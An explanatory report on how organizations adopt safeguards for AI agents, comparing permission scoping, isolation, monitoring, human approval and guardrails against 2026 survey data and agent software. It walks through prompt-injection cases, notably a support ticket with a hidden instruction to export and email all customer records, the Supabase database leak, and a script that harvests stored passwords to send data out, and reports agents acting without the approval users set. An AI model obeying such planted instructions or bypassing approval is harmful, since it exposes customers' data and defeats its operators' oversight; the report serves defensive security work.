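# Why organizations adopt some AI agent safeguards readily and neglect others

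## Agent safeguards and what counts as adopting one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on files, systems and networks over many steps. Asked about a late delivery, an agent can look up the order, issue a refund and write to the customer, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. A layer of software between the model and its tools, called the harness, passes instructions to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, applies it to anything from a single assistant to layered systems in which agents hand work to sub-agents.

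A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an agent's actions. The five kinds considered here are permission scoping, isolation, monitoring, human approval and guardrails. Companies that run agents seem to restrict agents' permissions more often than they isolate agents, though survey results differ on which safeguards are common. Some of that difference is probably due to inconsistent terminology, since two companies that both report "sandboxing" can have very different measures in place.

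Most of the five safeguards are older than agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed comments the US government had collected on agent security and found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. How much adapting a safeguard needs depends a good deal on whether it can attach to a system the company already runs.

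### A ticket with a hidden instruction

A company that sells software by subscription might use an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads incoming tickets, looks up accounts in the customer database, drafts replies and emails them. A ticket arrives about a billing error. It also contains an instruction, written below the complaint in white text on a white background, to export all customer records and email them to an outside address.

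This can work because a language model has no separate channel for instructions. It predicts the next piece of text from everything it is given, including both the company's directions and the stranger's ticket. Security specialists call the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by forcing the database to treat input as data, but there may never be an equivalent fix for language models. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is tricked into using them for someone with low privileges.

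Researchers at General Analysis staged something very close to this in 2025. A developer asked an AI coding tool, connected to a database run on Supabase's software, to list recent support tickets. One ticket contained instructions to read private data and write them back into the ticket, where the attacker could see them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, pointed out that the tool was using a database account that bypassed the rules on who may read which rows. In its reply, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the company said that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It accepted that the risk was real. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools.)

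Software developer Simon Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The support agent's job requires all three, but taking away any one of them defeats the attack.

### Permission scoping

Permission scoping means giving an agent only the credentials and allowed actions its task needs. It applies the old principle of least privilege, that every user or program should have only the access its work requires. It controls the agent's requests to other systems through the identity system, the software a company uses to issue accounts and credentials and decide who may access what. A company can add a second checkpoint at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such a gateway and explains its design in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore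 chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. The gateway refuses every tool call unless a written rule permits it, and it omits tools the agent could never use from the list the agent sees.

If the support agent's credential gives access only to the account of the customer who wrote the ticket, the export fails whatever the model outputs. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule gives the same result, because an agent reading a stranger's ticket should then have no access to the customer list, which the stranger has no right to see.

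Now suppose the agent must search across accounts because customers open duplicates and then dispute the bills. Its credential covers the whole customer table. The identity system correctly identifies the agent, and the database confirms that it may read the rows and releases the records, although nobody has stolen or forged anything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states the problem directly: "A runtime credential is not task authority". Fixing it requires checking each request against the task as well as the identity, including which ticket is open, how many records the agent requests and where they are going. The source of each fact also matters. In AWS's design, the customer's identity comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, but quantities and product types come from the model's output, so the rules must limit their values.

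The timing of a check also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical ticket-sorting agent whose permissions the company checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on stored approvals, and the attacker moves across to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

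A research design called CaMeL goes further than these safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it turns the user's command into a small program in a restricted language and tracks where every piece of data came from. An export could then never go to an email address taken from a ticket, even with a valid credential.

### Isolation

Isolation means running an agent in an environment, often called a sandbox, that limits which files, systems and networks it can reach. The limits apply to the agent's process and everything that process starts. Isolation works beneath the agent, in the operating system, the virtualization layer or the network, so engineers can add it to the cloud platform, container tooling and firewalls they already maintain. OpenAI warns that a harness, which coordinates an agent's work, does not inherently isolate anything.

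The main forms differ in how much the agent shares with the host machine:

- A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape.
- A user-space kernel puts a substitute kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the agent and the host. gVisor is an example, and it plugs into Docker and Kubernetes, the usual tools for running containers.
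- A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the agent a whole kernel of its own on pared-down simulated hardware. Firecracker, an open-source program for creating them, leaves out graphics and most support for old devices, as its developer AWS explains.
- Restricted network access permits connections only to approved destinations, and a company can combine it with any of the others.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks full virtualization above gVisor, and gVisor above anything that shares the host's kernel. But it lists virtualization only as a recommended control, while network limits are mandatory.

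Isolation does little to protect against the ticket as first described. The database and the mail service are outside the sandbox, and the agent reaches both through tools the company connected on purpose. Network limits would block a direct connection to the attacker's server, but not an email sent through the company's own mail service.

The result reverses if the agent can also run scripts in order to open attachments. Following the hidden line, it now writes a script that searches the machine for stored passwords, logs in to the database with one of them and sends the records out over a new connection. AWS's gateway can't check this traffic because it doesn't pass through the gateway. NVIDIA makes the general point that once an agent starts another process, controls inside the application can't monitor it, but controls in the operating system still apply. A sandbox would stop this attack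 if it contained none of those passwords and allowed connections only to a short list of destinations. A company with careful permissions can therefore still have a serious security gap if it doesn't isolate its agents.

Isolation can also keep an agent away from real data. Supabase concluded that agents should connect to development copies or anonymized records, never to production. This is sound advice for a developer building an application, and it would have stopped the General Analysis attack, but a support agent cannot do its job without live customer records.

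### Monitoring, human approval and guardrails

Monitoring means recording and reviewing what an agent does, during the action or after it. It connects to the logging and alerting systems that security teams already watch. In the ticket case, monitoring reveals the export. If the review comes the next morning, the company learns whom to notify but cannot recover the data. Software that compares behaviour with a baseline in real time could pause an agent that normally opens one row when it reads the entire customer table, which could limit the loss.

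The valid credential makes this harder because, as the Australian Signals Directorate cautions, actions under a trusted identity produce logs that look legitimate. To be useful, a record must connect the export to the ticket that triggered it, so it must include the task and destination as well as the account name. David C also recommends monitoring failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right.

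Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. It applies to one pending action at a time and is built into the harness or the workflow software where staff already approve refunds and payments. It stops the export if the company requires approval for the right action and the reviewer understands the request, but neither is certain. OpenAI discusses a similar agent, which reads customer cases and drafts replies, and observes that approval before sending does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or block other ways for that data to leave. The reviewer also needs to see what will be sent and where, and a prompt to approve use of the email tool shows almost none of this. People who see many such prompts start to approve them without reading, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that some arrangements create only an illusion of oversight.

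A guardrail is an instruction, filter or second model meant to keep an agent's behaviour within bounds. It attaches to the model service and acts on the text going into and out of the model. It is often a provider-native control, meaning it comes bundled with the AI model or cloud service a company already buys. A guardrail may or may not catch the hidden line. Supabase wrapped query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands, tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Filters for known phrases are even less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

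That is a reason not to rely on guardrails alone, and OpenAI says not to rely solely on any advisory check when an effect must never happen automatically. Guardrails may still be worth keeping, because fixed rules strict enough to stop every attack might leave the agent unable to do much. A filter that catches most attacks lets a company keep the rules looser.

The distinction between guardrails and permission scoping also depends on how people use the terms. The Australian Signals Directorate counts deny lists and safety policies on software interfaces as guardrails. Under the definitions used here, a deny list that a gateway enforces is permission scoping, because nothing the model outputs can override it. Survey respondents face the same ambiguity.

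### Five degrees of adoption

A company has bought a safeguard when it owns a product that includes one, even if it wasn't looking for one. It has switched the safeguard on when the safeguard runs on real traffic. It enforces the safeguard when the safeguard can block an action or, for monitoring, when someone has to act on the alerts. Even an enforced safeguard may not cover the company's riskiest agents, and it may not have been tested.

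A safeguard can be switched on without being enforced, and the difference can be a single setting. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a mode in which the gateway evaluates a rule against every request and records the result but blocks nothing. If the support company wrote a rule against bulk reads and left it in this mode, the export prompted by the hidden instruction would still go through, and a counter of decisions the rule would have changed would go up by one. A second setting covers the whole set of rules and overrides the settings on individual rules, so even a rule marked "active" may block nothing. The mode is useful for testing, and AWS advises customers to watch days or weeks of traffic before choosing a threshold. But a company that never goes on to enforce the rule could still truthfully answer that it has agent permissions in place.

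Coverage requires knowing which agents are risky. OpenAI suggests identifying the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone or something else must decide. By that measure, the support agent, with its bulk access and email tool, ranks far above a coding agent that can only propose changes for review. A company could enforce scoping on nine out of ten agents and still leave out the riskiest one. A safeguard can also cover only part of an agent. NVIDIA found that many coding tools sandbox only the commands they run, while add-on scripts and connectors start outside the sandbox.

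The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a usable standard for testing: controls should be "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". In the running example, testing means planting a ticket with a hidden instruction and checking whether any records get out. It also means trying the emergency stop, because a credential the agent has already obtained may still work after the task ends.

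Companies do not have to go through the degrees of adoption in order. A small team can test a free sandbox without buying one, and a cautious team may test a safeguard on a single agent before extending it to others.

### Who decides and who puts up with it

Published guidance assigns duties more often than it records who carries them out. The table is therefore an inference from how each safeguard works and the duties the guidance assigns, and practice will vary by company.

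| Safeguard | Who usually decides | Who bears the daily inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| Permission scoping | Security team, through the identity system or gateway | Developers and staff whose agents lack some access they need |
| Isolation | Platform engineers, often at the security team's request | Developers, whose tools and connections break or need exceptions |
| Monitoring | Security team | Security analysts who sort the alerts |
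| Human approval | Business owner of the process; for coding agents, often the developer | Whoever must click: support staff or developers |
| Guardrails | Developers building the agent, or the model provider by default | Users whose legitimate requests the filter blocks |

Permission scoping stands out because the security team can do much of it alone. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises that security, compliance and operations teams can set an agent's access to tools without changing its code. Isolation usually needs at least two groups to cooperate, one to build the environment and another to work inside it. For human approval, the Australian Signals Directorate insists that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must confirm an action. The person who confirms it is often not the one who made that decision.

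People inconvenienced by a safeguard can also bypass it. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push users towards less governed tools, and none of the five safeguards covers an agent running on somebody's private account. In the smallest firms, the same person chooses the safeguard, spends time setting it up and clicks through the approvals. Supabase noted that "there are no security teams in vibe coding", referring to people who build and launch software alone by directing an AI.

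## What surveys of companies report

The evidence that companies restrict agents' permissions more often than they isolate agents comes mostly from two surveys that VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, published in 2026. Other 2026 surveys used different questions about the same safeguards, and in two of them permissions look weak. Almost all the figures are self-reported by companies, and security vendors paid for most of the research.

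### VentureBeat's June survey

VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports a June 2026 survey of 107 organizations with more than 100 employees. The respondents were volunteers, about two-thirds of whom worked at companies with 1,000 or fewer employees, and 45% had the final say on AI purchases. VentureBeat warns that the results indicate a general direction and are not precise measurements.

When describing their company's agent security in practice, 49% of respondents said they enforce scoped permissions while agents run, 47% said they observe what agents do, and 30% said they isolate their highest-risk agents in sandboxes. Respondents could choose several answers.

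With 107 respondents, these percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true values that fits the data, is 39% to 58% for enforcement and 22% to 39% for isolation. The gap between the two is more certain than those ranges suggest, because the same companies answered for both. About 20 more companies chose enforcement than isolation. Even in the least favourable case, where no company chose both, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But these calculations treat the volunteers as a random sample, and companies that care about agent security may be more likely to answer such a survey.

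Some respondents may also have been counting simpler tools as agents. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports a parallel survey of 101 organizations, in which 71% said that a quarter or fewer of their deployed "agents" could complete multi-step work alone. A company whose riskiest agent drafts text for an employee to read has little reason to isolate it, so some of the 70% without sandboxes may not need them. That can't be true of all of them, since 18% of the June respondents reported a confirmed security incident involving an agent and another 36% reported a near-miss.

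VentureBeat emphasizes differences by company size, but its sample is too small to establish them. The share of companies that report isolating their high-risk agents falls from 35% among those with 101 to 1,000 employees to 20% among larger ones, while the rate of incidents and near-misses rises from 49% to 63%. The larger group contains only about 35 companies, so 20% is seven companies, and the interval for that figure runs from 10% to 36%. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from isolation being about 3 points higher at the larger companies to 32 points lower. Large companies may well isolate agents as often as mid-sized ones do, and the rise in incidents is no more certain. Since a large company probably has more high-risk agents, it also has to do more work before it can truthfully say that it isolates them.

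### Shared credentials and incidents

Agents that share a credential also share its access, which undermines permission scoping. In the June survey, 74 of the 107 companies had at least some agents that shared credentials, and 47 of those 74 (63.5%) had suffered an incident or near-miss in the past year. Of the 22 companies where every agent had its own scoped identity, 9 (40.9%) had suffered one.

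VentureBeat says that this is an association and not proof of a cause, but adds that the 23-point difference "suggests significance". The difference falls just short of statistical significance by the usual test, because its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 46 points. If two more of the 22 companies had reported trouble, the gap would have shrunk to under 14 points. The number of agents a company runs could also explain the gap. A company with many agents has more chances to let two of them share a key and more chances for one of them to go wrong, even if the sharing does no harm.

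In the survey, 32% of companies, or about 34, said that every agent had its own scoped and managed identity. VentureBeat counts only 22 as fully scoped. The other dozen or so had apparently also chosen an answer indicating that some agents shared credentials. VentureBeat allowed several answers because practice can vary across a company's agents, but a company can't give every agent its own identity and also let some of them share. So about a third of the companies that claimed the strongest form of the safeguard contradicted themselves within a single question. Most survey answers can't be checked this way, and there is little reason to think they are more reliable.

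### The later survey

VentureBeat had reported a second wave by August 2026. In it, 65% of companies said they enforced agent permissions, 18% said they isolated high-risk agents and 8% said they did both, according to *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*. Published summaries of this wave give neither the sample size nor the question wording. They do report that 49% of companies gave each agent a unique identity, and that 11 of those also isolated agents. If the 11 are companies, and are one in five of those with unique agent identities, as the headline implies, about 110 companies took part.

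Enforcement rose 16 points from June, and isolation fell 12. Different companies probably answered, or the question changed, since two in five of the companies using sandboxes are unlikely to have dismantled them over the summer. Either change could also explain the rise in enforcement. VentureBeat's figures had also swung in an earlier series, in which monitoring rose from 24% of security budgets in February, with 50 respondents, to 45% in March, with 20.

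Only 8% of companies both enforce permissions and isolate agents, which is oddly low. If the two practices were unrelated, about 12% would do both (65% of 18% is 11.7%), and one would expect more than that because a careful company should tend to do both. But about 44% of the companies that isolate agents also enforce permissions, compared with about 70% of the rest. In the sample of 110, 9 companies do both, compared with the 13 expected if the practices were unrelated. A shortfall this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Some companies may treat a sandbox as a substitute for careful permissions. Or some respondents may have picked the one answer that described them best when they could have chosen several, in which case the figures for both practices are too low, including the 18% for isolation.

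About 20% of companies that secured their agents' identities also isolate their agents, compared with 18% of all companies in the survey. The small difference suggests that companies decide on the two safeguards separately.

Companies' answers about agent identity remained inconsistent. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports that nearly two-thirds of companies still had credential sharing. That share and the 49% that reported a unique identity for each agent add up to more than 100%, so at least one company in eight seems to have reported both.

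### Bundled tools, budgets and purchases

The most consistent finding in VentureBeat's surveys is that companies secure agents with the tools that came with their AI model or cloud service. In June, 82% named a provider-native control as their primary layer of agent security. OpenAI's guardrails were the most common, used by 51% of companies. Products from specialist vendors were each in the low single digits, and only 5% of companies had no dedicated tooling. OpenAI had also led in a spring wave of 110 companies, at 26%, but VentureBeat worded that question differently, so the two figures don't show a trend. In the later wave, 92% relied on model and cloud providers. These answers show only that companies have a product, which is the lowest degree of adoption.

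Companies seem happy with these tools. The 82 respondents who rated them in June gave an average of 4.2 out of 5, with 4.36 at mid-sized companies and 3.97 at larger ones. Yet 59% planned to add or replace a security product within a year. Another survey asked 3,600 decision-makers a different question, and 87% said their AI controls needed to work better (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The two results are compatible, since someone can like a product and still want it improved, and few managers would say that a control needs no improvement.

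In the later wave, companies that had suffered incidents rated their tools higher than companies that hadn't. VentureBeat attributes this to gratitude for a narrow escape. A more mundane explanation is that better tools detect more incidents. Companies that isolate their riskiest agents were less satisfied than others, perhaps because running a sandbox causes daily inconvenience that a bundled guardrail doesn't.

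Spending is modest. In June 34% of companies devoted 5% or less of their security budget to agents, 46% devoted between 6% and 10%, and 24% devoted more. (The shares add up to slightly over 100%.) This roughly agrees with a February survey of 300 business leaders by Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, which put the average at 6%, according to Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*

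Incidents seem to prompt companies to buy security products, or at least plan to. Among companies that had had an incident or near-miss, 42% intended to add or replace an agent security product within 90 days, compared with 14% of the others. These percentages are consistent with 24 of 57 companies and 7 of 50, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Among companies with a confirmed incident, the figure was 53%, but this is less reliable because it represents 10 of 19 companies.

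Only 12% of all respondents, however, were considering buying a product for managing agents' identities, and the share was about the same among companies that had both shared credentials and suffered an incident. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, similarly found that after incidents, fewer organizations were giving priority to permission control (19%) than to risk management (29%) or monitoring (28%).

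### Two surveys in which permissions look weak

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for software interfaces and agents. All worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 48.5% were very confident, and 45.5% somewhat confident, that their agents had no more access than they needed. But when asked how they grant access, only 32.7% said agents get the minimum their task requires. Another 38.1% grant broad standing access and review it periodically, and 7.9% grant broad access that they rarely or never review. Nearly 11% give an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% have no consistent process.

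At least 61% of the respondents were confident in their agents' access without having limited it to the task. At least 16% were "very confident" without practising least privilege, even assuming that every company that does practise it was also very confident. Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of security, thinks such confidence usually comes from staff having followed a process. Some of it may also be sincere and reasonable, since an agent such as the one that searches for duplicate accounts may need the whole customer table.

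Cequence announced the result as the share of companies that "actually enforce" least privilege, which overstates what EMA asked. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the question was about the access that new agents receive, but an agent can start with narrow access and accumulate more. Checking an agent's authorization when it attempts an action is closer to enforcement, and 34% of companies said they did this. Another 38% relied on periodic reviews of policy and 21% on standing permissions. The sample also included companies that were still evaluating agents, and some may have described what they intended to do.

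Among EMA's respondents, 54.5% required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while 32.2% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). EMA's results were better than VentureBeat's June results on identity but worse on permissions. A single difference between the samples, such as EMA's larger companies, would not easily explain both results.

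The second survey seems to reverse VentureBeat's order. Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into separate zones, surveyed 1,100 technology and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that when respondents each picked two main controls for AI, explicitly defining the agent's permitted actions ranked last. Guardrails, containment from outside the agent and human oversight ranked near the top. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a quarter of respondents picked defined permissions. Yet 69% of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat.

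### How the surveys can disagree

Much of the conflict between the Illumio and VentureBeat results arises because Illumio asked about companies' *main* controls, while VentureBeat asked about *any* controls they used. Suppose 100 companies all scope their agents' permissions, and 30 of them also use sandboxes. Those 30 consider sandboxes and guardrails their two main controls, while the other 70 consider guardrails and human approval theirs. If a survey asked which controls they used, all 100 would report scoped permissions and 30 would report sandboxes. If it asked for their two main controls, none would name scoped permissions, but 30 would still name sandboxes. Questions about main controls probably undercount permissions in this way, because a security team may regard them as basic and name something newer.

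Defined permissions ranked last, at 25%, but may be only a few points behind the control ranked just above them. If every respondent named two of the six controls, the shares would add up to 200% and average 33%.

The surveys still conflict on containment. It ranked above defined permissions, so at least a quarter of Illumio's respondents called it a main control. If they were naming controls their companies use, that share is consistent with the 30% in VentureBeat's June survey but not with the 18% in the later one. The simplest explanation is that "outside containment" covers more than sandboxes. A firewall between an agent and the payroll system would count, even if the agent ran on an ordinary server.

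For permission scoping, the share depends heavily on how demanding the question is:

| What respondents said about their agents | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat confident that agents have no excess access | 94% | EMA, in SecureWorld |
| Conduct permission reviews | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security |
| Enforce scoped permissions while agents run | 49% in June, 65% later | VentureBeat |
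| Check authorization when an agent attempts an action | 34% | EMA, in TechInformed |
| Give agents only the access their task requires | 33% | EMA, in SecureWorld |
| Name defined permissions as one of two main controls | 25% | Illumio, in Lagonsin |
| Automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope | 11% | Cloud Security Alliance, in The Paypers |

The last row reflects worst on the organizations, but it somewhat understates how many could stop an agent. In that survey, another 38% required human approval when an agent exceeded its scope, which also stops the action if the approver is paying attention, and a further 24% required only a log entry. So about half of the organizations had some means of stopping an agent that exceeded its scope, while two-thirds reviewed permissions and 66% said they had clear guardrails defining what agents may do.

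Two of the rows are hard to reconcile. VentureBeat's June figure for enforcing scoped permissions at runtime is 15 points above EMA's figure for checking authorization when an agent acts, although the two practices sound similar. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But scoped permissions can still be broad. If a company gives an agent a role that covers half the customer database, and the database enforces that role on every request, the company can truthfully tell VentureBeat that it enforces scoped permissions, even though it would fail EMA's test of least privilege.

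People also judge their own company more favorably than companies in general. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than necessary. That is close to the opposite of EMA's 94%, but the statement was about agents in general, so respondents could agree without admitting anything about their own company.

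Sponsors can also influence a survey's results through their choice of questions, without tampering with the answers. Cequence sells protection that governs what agents do, and its survey found a shortage of checks at the moment of action. Illumio sells network segmentation, and it complained that only 27% of its respondents thought advanced AI had made segmentation more important. Token Security, which commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance survey on permission reviews, sells identity tools for agents and concluded that companies need to keep agents' access tied to their purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Aembit, an identity vendor, financed the survey on excess access and helped write the questionnaire. VentureBeat has no security product to sell, but it presented its surveys at a conference it runs, and worrying findings make a better story than reassuring ones.

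Respondents have reason to overstate what their companies do, while sponsors have reason to ask questions that expose what is missing. EMA's 33% could therefore be too high or too low, and repeating the survey with more companies would not correct either bias.

Reported incident rates depend heavily on how a survey defines an incident. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the security vendor Zenity commissioned, just under half of organizations reported an agent-related security incident. EMA found that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, including near-misses. Illumio found that 76% had seen any "issue or warning sign". A survey by the software company Gravitee put the rate at 88%, according to OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds*. Economist Enterprise's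 *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data-recovery company Rubrik supported, reported the highest rate, 98% for a "disruptive agent-related incident". These rates are not comparable across surveys, and one survey's incident rates cannot be validly combined with another's figures on safeguards.

### Monitoring and human approval

The surveys report similar rates of monitoring when their questions are about equally strict. VentureBeat's June figure was 47%. In a report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for the software company OpenText, 53% said they continuously monitor AI performance and evaluate its decisions. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 45% could trace an agent's whole session and 43% kept audit logs that recorded context, while 19% had none of the controls on its list. EMA's respondents were also split almost evenly, and 46% could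 not easily produce a full record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days.

The surveys' results diverge when the questions change. Illumio found that 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure fell to 28% under the stricter test of tracing an agent's actions to a person or system in *every* environment. About half of companies probably keep a useful record of some agents, but far fewer could reconstruct an incident in every environment. Stopping an incident is harder still, and only 32% of EMA's respondents could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes.

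Companies commonly require human approval for risky actions, but less often for other actions. The Paypers reports that in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but required review of higher-risk ones, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% gave agents full autonomy. In a poll about AI in general by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage IT, 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, 26% said humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 20% did not know how their organization oversees AI. The last figure is useful because many surveys give respondents little opportunity to say they don't know.

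Companies also seem to be requiring human approval less often. In Illumio's survey, 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. If companies do let it, some agents will be setting the limits that permission scoping depends on.

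### How common scoping and isolation are

The best-supported finding is limited to two waves of VentureBeat's survey, in which more companies chose enforcing permissions than isolating their riskiest agents when offered both answers. The margins are hard to attribute to chance, but the size of the gap is much less certain, since it grew from 19 points to 47 within a few months.

Half to two-thirds of companies say they scope their agents' access in some form, but only about a third limit it strictly to the task. Permission reviews are about as common as the looser kind of scoping. In EMA's survey, 68% had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment, so these reviews are not always a formality. Most companies in that survey that connect agents to outside tools limit the connections to an approved list, but fewer than half of those with a list have a dedicated team that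 regularly maintains and audits it.

In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of the more than 300 security chiefs surveyed could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what actions they were authorized to take. Okta sells identity systems, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Still, a company can hardly limit an agent to its task if it doesn't know what the agent can reach. Security MEA's *90% of Firms Pressure Security Teams to Loosen AI Identity Controls* reports that 59% of organizations lacked workable alternatives to standing access, which stays in place whether or not a task needs it. Together, these results make it likely that considerably more companies have adopted permission scoping in name than effectively limit what their agents can access.

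The claim that isolation is rare has weaker support than its frequent repetition suggests. It is based on VentureBeat's figures of 30% and 18%, while Illumio's respondents apparently consider some form of containment one of their main controls. If scoping is defined as task-limited access, it is hardly more common, at about 33%, than isolation was in June.

That comparison makes isolation look better than it should, however. EMA asked respondents to choose among several detailed descriptions of how they grant access, and many who felt confident chose an unflattering one. None of these surveys asked similarly detailed questions about isolation, such as whether the sandbox restricts network connections, whether it contains stored passwords or whether anyone has tried to break out of it. A plain container with open internet access could count as a sandbox in VentureBeat's survey. Stricter questions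 would probably lower the figure for isolation too, but nobody has measured by how much.

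## What agent software and product defaults show

Anyone can inspect open-source agent software, product documentation and published configuration files. These show which safeguards are available, which are on by default, and how some people configure them. They don't show what a company runs in private. For example, OpenAI requires the copies of its coding agent Codex that it uses internally to stay inside a sandbox, and it restricts which network destinations they can reach. Nobody could learn either fact from the version that customers install. Inspecting settings also can't establish that a safeguard works against an attacker.

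### Isolation and logging in 70 agent projects

Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared the harnesses of 70 publicly available agent projects. Wei fixed the list on 23 March 2026, after searching code repositories, following citations in related research and tracing links from projects already found. Projects normally needed at least about 500 lines of code and inspectable features beyond a single model call, such as tool integration or safety controls. Wei used public source code for 67 projects and other public material for the remaining three, including a leaked copy of the source for the coding agent Claude Code. AI agents located the relevant code, and people made the final classifications. When human reviewers rechecked 15 projects, they initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

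Wei sorted the projects into four levels of isolation:

| Isolation level | Share of projects | Where the agent's commands run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Directly on the host machine |
| Process separation | 45% | In separate processes with basic resource limits |
| Containers | 31% | In containers that control access to files and networks |
| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% | In a code format that grants only specific capabilities |

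The share of projects with isolation is 83% if process separation counts and 38% if it does not. The definition used here requires a boundary on what the agent can reach, and an ordinary child process can usually open the same files and network connections as the program that started it. Most of the 45% that have only process separation would therefore probably not qualify. A company that wants such a boundary around one of these harnesses has to build it.

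The shares are approximate, since no whole number of projects out of 70 comes to 45%. Taken at face value, 38% is somewhat higher than the 30% and 18% of companies that told VentureBeat they isolate their riskiest agents. Companies that have a sandbox available but don't use it would produce a difference in that direction. But the comparison is loose, because Wei gives a small teaching project the same weight as an industrial system.

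Logging is weaker than isolation. Wei found that 40% of the projects keep no record of security events, 35% keep only simple text logs, 20% keep structured records of who did what and when, and 5% keep records designed to expose tampering. In the surveys, about half of companies said they monitor their agents. Both findings could be true because a company can log an agent's actions at the database or the gateway. But a company that relies on the harness alone for logging would often be unable to reconstruct what its agent did.

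Wei describes approaches to human approval that range from none, through one-off confirmations, to written policies that specify when a person must confirm, but doesn't report what share of projects use each. Wei also reports that every project with container isolation has a policy engine, compared with 23% of the rest. This would suggest that developers who isolate agents also control them in other ways, but the supporting statistics can't be right, because they give 89% as the share of projects with both features when only 31% use containers.

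### Prompts and automated reviewers

Permission scoping is harder to find in source code, because a harness can support narrow permissions that nobody has written. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined how agents let users write such permissions. It compared 21 proposed permission systems, most from academic papers, with five commercial agents that the researchers tried in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

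Each proposed system pursues at least one of three aims: sparing the user work, stating rules in a formally precise way, and enforcing them with ordinary code instead of a model's judgement. MiniScope, for example, automates least privilege by using a mathematical solver to find the smallest set of privileges that will do the job. None of the 21 proposed systems fully achieves all three aims. The commercial agents rarely pursued any of these aims. Their users mostly got either frequent requests for approval or an automated reviewer they could barely see or adjust.

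ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, they found no permissions to set for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking for approval, even with its "Needs approval" setting selected. The browser's console showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. Codex was more open about its automated reviewer, which was off by default, but users could not turn it on for only some tools.

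This report counts an approval prompt as human approval and a reviewing model as a guardrail. Neither narrows the agent's credentials, but products present both as permissions. A company whose staff use these agents could therefore sincerely report that it enforces agent permissions when it has no permission scoping. This may partly explain why VentureBeat's figures for enforcement are so much higher than the share of companies that told EMA they limit agents to what a task needs.

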